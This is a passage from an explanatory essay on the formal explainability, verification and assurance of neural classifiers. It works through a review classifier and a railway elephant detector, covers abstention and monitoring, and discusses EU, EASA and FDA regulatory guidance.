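- A completion count is the number of ways to fill in the remaining inputs that would change the label. If we fix the first two features as present, the other three have eight combinations, and only the one with none of them changes the label.

For neural networks, deciding whether a contrastive reason of a given size exists is NP-complete, just like verifying a ReLU network.

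A small sufficient reason is harder to find, because the question has two stages:

Is there a set S of at most k inputs such that, for every setting z of the others, the label stays the same?

Anyone who proposes a set of inputs as a sufficient reason for a classification must show that no setting of the other inputs changes the classification. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a result that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for neural networks. Most computer scientists believe that the class Σ₂ᴾ contains harder problems than NP does. The same task is NP-hard even for decision trees, which people often regard as easy to interpret.

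A faster verifier wouldn't remove this difficulty. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) considers networks that add up separate results for small groups of inputs. Even if each group has only a few inputs, finding the smallest sufficient reason can require exponentially many calls to a verifier, under standard assumptions. If each input has its own result, the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The charity could therefore make its classifier much easier to explain by preventing inputs from interacting, but single pixels mean little without their neighbours.

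Explanations are also harder to find when unrealistic inputs must be excluded. A set of zebra pixels may fail to be a sufficient reason only because some pattern of static in the other pixels changes the label. Amir and colleagues consider a decision tree that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. A computer can quickly find a sufficient reason from which no single pixel can be dropped, but the task becomes NP-hard if a neural network is used to classify which images are realistic.

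### Worst cases and ordinary networks

As with verification, these results don't show that the shop's network is one of the difficult ones. The same applies to finding the smallest circuit. A network with 72 filters has about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible circuits, and one step of Hadad and colleagues' search for the smallest is an NP-complete problem. But modern solvers often handle that step efficiently, and the search found a smallest circuit in some runs on the digit classifier.

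*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives another example of the difference. For systems described by logic circuits, deciding whether an input can be removed without ever changing the system's decisions is coNP-complete. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers are quick to verify (*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, 2026). Here, two cases that differ only in that input but need different decisions are enough to show that the answer is no.

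Simas still settled the question for a classifier of handwritten digits that divides each image into 16 blocks with four possible values each, which allows 4.3 billion combinations. The classifier was a decision tree, which sorts the combinations into groups and gives every combination in a group the same label, so it was enough to compare the groups. Eleven blocks determined every prediction on 510 held-out images, but 15 were necessary to determine the predictions for all possible combinations.

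An explanation that fits every test image can therefore be false in general. This matters most when there are attackers. The example relied on a structure that neural networks usually lack, so it is weak evidence that ordinary networks will be as easy to analyse.

### Three meanings of "infeasible"

When people say that analysing a large network is infeasible, they may mean that it currently takes too much computing time. This is clearly true of many tasks, though the time needed can fall. At 50 minutes for every three images, finding proved circuits for 10,000 photographs would take nearly four months of computing, even with the 72-filter network.

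They may instead mean that no method can be quick on every network. The hardness results support this claim, and faster computers won't change it. But the results don't show whether a particular network is hard to analyse, and developers can sometimes choose a design that makes analysis easier.

The third possibility is that no short description exists, in which case no amount of computing would find one. A counting argument shows that most arbitrary functions have no short description. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that assign each combination a yes or no. A complete list of one function's answers takes 1,024 bits. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions of under 1,000 bits, so fewer than one function in 16 million can have a description that short.

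The sentiment direction shows that parts of trained networks are simple. However, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* speculates that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. The guess is based on small models, but it fits the difficulty the paper reports.

Some of the length may also come from the task, because a faithful description has to include facts such as how long a battery should last in each kind of product. The description might be a short procedure and a very long table, more like the Linux source code than a page of rules. Nobody would read the whole thing, but someone could look up an entry and check it, which would still be a great improvement on unexplained weights.

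A complete analysis currently takes too many resources for the shop to rely on one. It is not known whether the shop's network also lacks a short description.

### Analysis by AI

Analysing a network still takes a lot of human labour, but AI has already taken over some of it. GPT-4 judged the sentiment of the words that Tigges and colleagues sampled, with only a brief check by people. Three years later, GPT-4o wrote the material for Du and colleagues' 3,536 texts, and a person checked 80 items. Programs can also search for circuits automatically. An AI agent that could propose what each part of a network does, design a test and revise its proposal would remove much of the remaining work, including the eight years of naming features.

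This is plausible because people can check an explanation without trusting whoever wrote it. If an agent reports that a filter detects stripes, the charity can switch the filter off and see how well the network still classifies zebras. If a claim is stated formally, a verifier can check it.

The checks must be reliable, though. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments, most circuits that had passed a test on a few images failed elsewhere in the region. An agent that searched for explanations until one passed such a test would produce many more that fail in this way. A language model that names features could also share the classifier's mistakes. If both treat polite complaints as praise, the model may call a feature "positive sentiment" when people would not. People should therefore judge a random sample of the names.

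AI can't make a worst-case problem easy or shorten a description that is already as short as possible. But it may be able to answer questions about descriptions that are much too long for a person to work with. The shop could then ask whether any part of the network reacts to sarcasm and test the answer on its own reviews.

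## Deciding what can be claimed for a classifier

The shop now has human labels, a test score and perhaps a few proofs of robustness. Someone still has to decide whether to use the classifier and what to tell the people who will rely on it.

### Assurance cases

Safety engineers present this kind of decision as an assurance case, a written argument that a system is good enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions under which the evidence supports it. Engineers usually split a large claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence, so that a critic can identify exactly where the argument fails.

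The shop might claim that its classifier agrees with people on at least 92% of reviews, and offer the test on 2,000 reviews as evidence. The test supports the claim only if the shop drew the reviews at random, the developer had not already used them, and the annotators followed the guide, all of which the shop can check in its records. The shop also has to assume that next month's reviews will resemble the ones it tested, which it cannot check in any record.

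Bensalem and colleagues argue that claims about learned components have to be statistical. They consider a guarantee of no failures at all infeasible in practice, because nobody can fully predict the conditions of use. They also doubt that a network without failures exists for any real application, since "the failures are too easy to find". The guarantee they propose has the form

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

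Here err is the error rate in use, with each input weighted by how often it occurs, ε is the highest error rate the claim allows, and δ is the permitted chance that the claim is wrong. The shop's test already gives such a guarantee. The exact interval for the classifier's accuracy started at 92.9%, so ε is 7.1%. A 95% interval leaves at most a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so δ is 2.5%, which is the risk that the shop drew an unusually easy sample.

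Some engineers prefer to establish a boundary within which a system is definitely safe. Bensalem and colleagues think this suits simpler, more predictable systems. They seem to be right when the task is defined by human judgement, because there is no formula for the correct label and nobody can draw the boundary without one.

### A claim for the review classifier

Suppose the shop's classifier is a small network that reads sentence embeddings. With some invented details added to the earlier figures, a claim that the evidence supports might read:

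> Version 3 of the classifier agreed with the majority label on 94.0% of 2,000 reviews (95% interval: 92.9% to 95.0%). We drew the reviews at random from all English-language reviews received between 1 March and 31 August 2026. Three trained annotators labelled each review separately, using version 4 of our guide. Agreement was lowest for smoke alarms, at 36 of 40 reviews (76% to 97%). For 410 of 500 randomly chosen test reviews, a verifier proved that the classifier's label stays the same if no number in the embedding changes by more than 0.01. We have not examined other languages, products added since August, or reviews written to fool the classifier.

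The version number matters because a retrained copy can behave differently. The smoke-alarm interval is a little too narrow, because the shop picked the worst of 20 product types after seeing the results. An interval adjusted for all 20 comparisons would start at about 68%.

The sentence about the proof needs careful reading, because the proof covers only the small network, not the one that produces the embeddings, and it shows that a label is constant without showing that it is correct. The last sentence is the easiest to leave out, but a buyer who sells in French needs it more than they need the 94.0% figure to be given to one decimal place.

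### The overclaim "verified to detect sentiment"

A salesperson might shorten all this to "verified to detect sentiment". Each part of that phrase goes beyond the evidence:

| What a buyer would understand | What the shop has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone proved that the labels are correct | Proofs that 410 labels don't change under small changes to the embedding | A formula for the correct label |
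| The classifier recognises what customers feel | Agreement with the majority of three annotators | Evidence that the annotators understood the customers |
| It works on any text | A test on six months of one shop's English reviews | Tests on other kinds of text |
| It works equally well on every topic | 40 reviews of smoke alarms, four of them wrong | Enough labels for each product type |
| It will go on working | A test of one version on past reviews | Fresh labels after release |

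The phrase also leaves out the error rate. A buyer could reasonably take "verified" to mean that the classifier makes no errors, although it disagreed with people on 120 of the 2,000 test reviews.

### The same accuracy in three uses

If the shop uses the classifier to sort 10,000 reviews a month for staff, 94% accuracy means about 600 go in the wrong pile. Some unhappy customers will wait longer for a reply. The shop can probably accept that, especially if staff also skim the positive pile.

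Now suppose the shop runs a customer forum, and a classifier with the same accuracy removes abusive posts. Of 10,000 posts, 100 are abusive. If the classifier is right on 94% of both kinds, it removes 94 abusive posts and 594 acceptable ones, so 86% of its removals are mistakes. A program that never removed anything would be 99% accurate. For this use, the claim has to include the share of removals that are correct and the share of abusive posts that the classifier misses, because overall accuracy gives almost no information about either.

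The charity might want its photograph classifier to slow trains when an elephant is on the track. If elephants cross 500 times a year and the classifier misses 6% of crossings, 30 trains a year could get no warning. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one crossing in a thousand, the charity would need about 3,000 independent crossings without a miss, or six years of records. Drivers may also start to ignore the signal if they see many false alarms.

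A proof is more useful here if it addresses the dangerous mistake. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance by Grese and Pasareanu published by the University of York, describes targeted robustness, which rules out one particular wrong label near an input. In their example, a network predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast, and the proof shows that inputs close to a "fast" one never get the label "slow". The charity could try to prove that small changes to a photograph labelled "elephant" never change the label to "empty track". A change to "rhinoceros" would do no harm if trains slow down for both. But as Grese and Pasareanu note, such guarantees cover only small regions around individual inputs, so the charity would still need the six years of records.

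### Referring uncertain inputs to people

The shop can rely less on its classifier by letting it abstain. When the top label's score is below a threshold, the software sends the review to a person. The figures below are invented, but they follow a typical pattern. Many of the first reviews referred are ones the classifier got wrong, but as the threshold rises, fewer of the additional reviews are. People also make mistakes, particularly on difficult reviews.

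| Reviews referred, out of 10,000 | Classifier's accuracy on the rest | Classifier's errors | People's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| 500 | 95.5% | 430 | 75 | 505 |
| 1,000 | 96.6% | 310 | 120 | 430 |
| 2,000 | 97.9% | 170 | 180 | 350 |
| 4,000 | 98.7% | 80 | 240 | 320 |

Referring the first 500 reviews prevents 95 errors. Increasing referrals from 2,000 to 4,000 prevents only 30 more and, at 30 seconds a review, takes nearly 17 more hours of work.

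Where to stop depends on the cost of an error. Let p be the chance that the classifier mislabels a review, q the chance that a person does, C the cost of a wrong label and r the cost of having someone read the review. Referring it is worthwhile if

C × (p − q) > r.

If reading a review costs £0.25 and a wrong label costs £5, p has to exceed q by more than 5 percentage points for referral to save money. In the table, the average difference is 19 points for the first 500 reviews, 15 for the next 500, 8 for the next 1,000 and 1.5 for the last 2,000. The shop should therefore refer about 2,000 reviews. If a wrong label cost £50, the threshold would be half a point, and the shop should refer all 4,000.

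A claim about a classifier that abstains has to include the share of inputs it refers to people. In the last row, "98.7% accurate" would be true but misleading if the claim left out the 4,000 reviews that people had to read. Bensalem and colleagues describe the extreme case, where a check is so strict that every input triggers a warning, which makes the system safe but useless. The shop should also choose its threshold on one set of labelled reviews and measure the results on another.

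Abstention doesn't catch errors that the classifier makes with a high score. Human review doesn't help much if the reviewer simply accepts the classifier's answer, so reviewers should give their own answer before they see it. On the railway, there may be no time for a person to answer.

### Monitoring with fresh labels

The assumption that future reviews will resemble past ones needs regular checking. Suppose the shop labels 200 randomly chosen reviews each month, including ones the classifier didn't refer, and investigates if the classifier gets 20 or more wrong. If accuracy is still 94%, the shop can expect an average of 12 errors a month and a false alarm in about 2% of months.

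If accuracy fell to 88.9%, as in the example where the shop started selling video games, the check would have about a 72% chance of detecting the fall in the first month and about a 92% chance within two months. A smaller fall would take longer to detect or need more labels. The shop can also track the share of reviews that the classifier refers, which needs no labels. A sudden rise may mean that the reviews have changed, although accuracy can fall while the share stays the same.

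### A simpler check around the network

Another safeguard is a separate program that decides whether to accept the network's answer. Grese and Pasareanu suggest building one from proofs. Software groups similar training inputs that have the same label, and a verifier finds a distance from the centre of each group within which the network always gives that label. The program could then accept an answer only if the input is in one of these regions. This could work for a network with a few inputs, but few new photographs are likely to fall inside such small regions.

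Bensalem and colleagues propose a statistical check instead. It records the values in one of the network's later layers for inputs with known labels, groups inputs with similar values and draws a box around each group. The check accepts the network's answer for a new input if the input's values fall in a box of cases the network got right, and rejects it if they fall in a box of cases it got wrong.

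This requires estimating the network's error rate inside each box and how often new inputs fall inside any box. If 300 photographs fall in a box and the network classifies them all correctly, the rule of three puts its error rate there below about 1%. The charity should use new photographs for this, because the ones that determined the box's shape would make the network look too reliable. Bensalem and colleagues leave the mathematics of combining the two estimates for future work.

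A physical sensor avoids some of these difficulties. The charity could add a heat sensor beside the track and slow the train if either the sensor or the classifier detects an animal. The rule "if the sensor reads above a set level, show the slow signal" is a formal specification, so engineers could prove that the software follows it.

How much this helps depends on how often both devices fail at the same time. Suppose the classifier misses 6% of crossings and the sensor misses 5%. If their failures are independent, they will both miss 0.3% of crossings. But suppose 10% of crossings happen in heavy rain, when the classifier misses 42% and the sensor 41%, compared with 2% and 1% in other weather. The overall rates are still 6% and 5%, but even if failures are independent within each kind of weather, both devices will miss 1.7% of crossings, nearly six times as many. Bensalem and colleagues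 accept a single overall error rate for a component only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise they recommend a claim about the particular input. For the charity, that would mean at least giving separate figures for heavy rain.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, but sets no minimum percentage for accuracy. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it, so they can use measured performance as evidence and do not need a formula for the correct label.

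The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. One reason was the "delayed preparation of standards", which are supposed to set out how providers can comply.

Under the same regulation, a system counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to "prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property". Systems that only improve "service efficiency" don't qualify, so sorting reviews would not make the shop's classifier a safety component. Slowing trains for elephants is clearly a safety function, but whether Article 15 applies would also depend on the Act's lists of products and uses.

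### European aviation guidance

In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out the evidence it expects. Developers of ordinary aircraft software trace each part of a program to a written requirement. EASA accepts that this doesn't work for the parts of a system that learn from data and proposes "learning assurance" instead. Developers have to show that their data is correct, complete and representative, and that the trained model has "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities", meaning that it performs well on new data and in all foreseeable conditions.

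The paper also admits that "we may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'". In that case developers have to limit the remaining risk by other means. EASA also limits it by initially refusing machine learning in the functions whose failure would be most serious. For models trained on labelled data, it excludes the two highest of aviation's levels for grading airborne software. This seems sensible because, as Butler and Finelli described, testing can't demonstrate the very low failure rates that such functions need.

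In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) ties the amount of evidence needed to how far people rely on the system. An AI tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its outputs. But "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and developers have to show that the person has a workable role, with training and a way to override the system. They also have to explain how they will detect changes in the data after release.

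Much of this is still provisional. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. In June 2026, it published a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026).

### US guidance on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. Under the draft, the manufacturer of a network that diagnoses skin cancer can use the network's performance on validation data, measured against a clinical reference standard, as evidence. This standard serves the same purpose as the shop's majority label, and the manufacturer has to explain how the standard was set and what expertise that took.

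The labelling that the draft recommends for a device is similar to the shop's written claim. It includes the sources and size of the data, performance in important subgroups such as age and sex, and all known limitations. According to the draft, "All performance estimates should be provided with confidence intervals." If the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, the draft suggests telling doctors this, since they may see the network diagnose that form.

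The draft is not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, October 2026) reported that the agency wanted to finalise it within 12 months.

For devices that will be retrained, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe planned changes and the tests that each new version must pass. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

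The rules are less settled for devices built on general language models. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.
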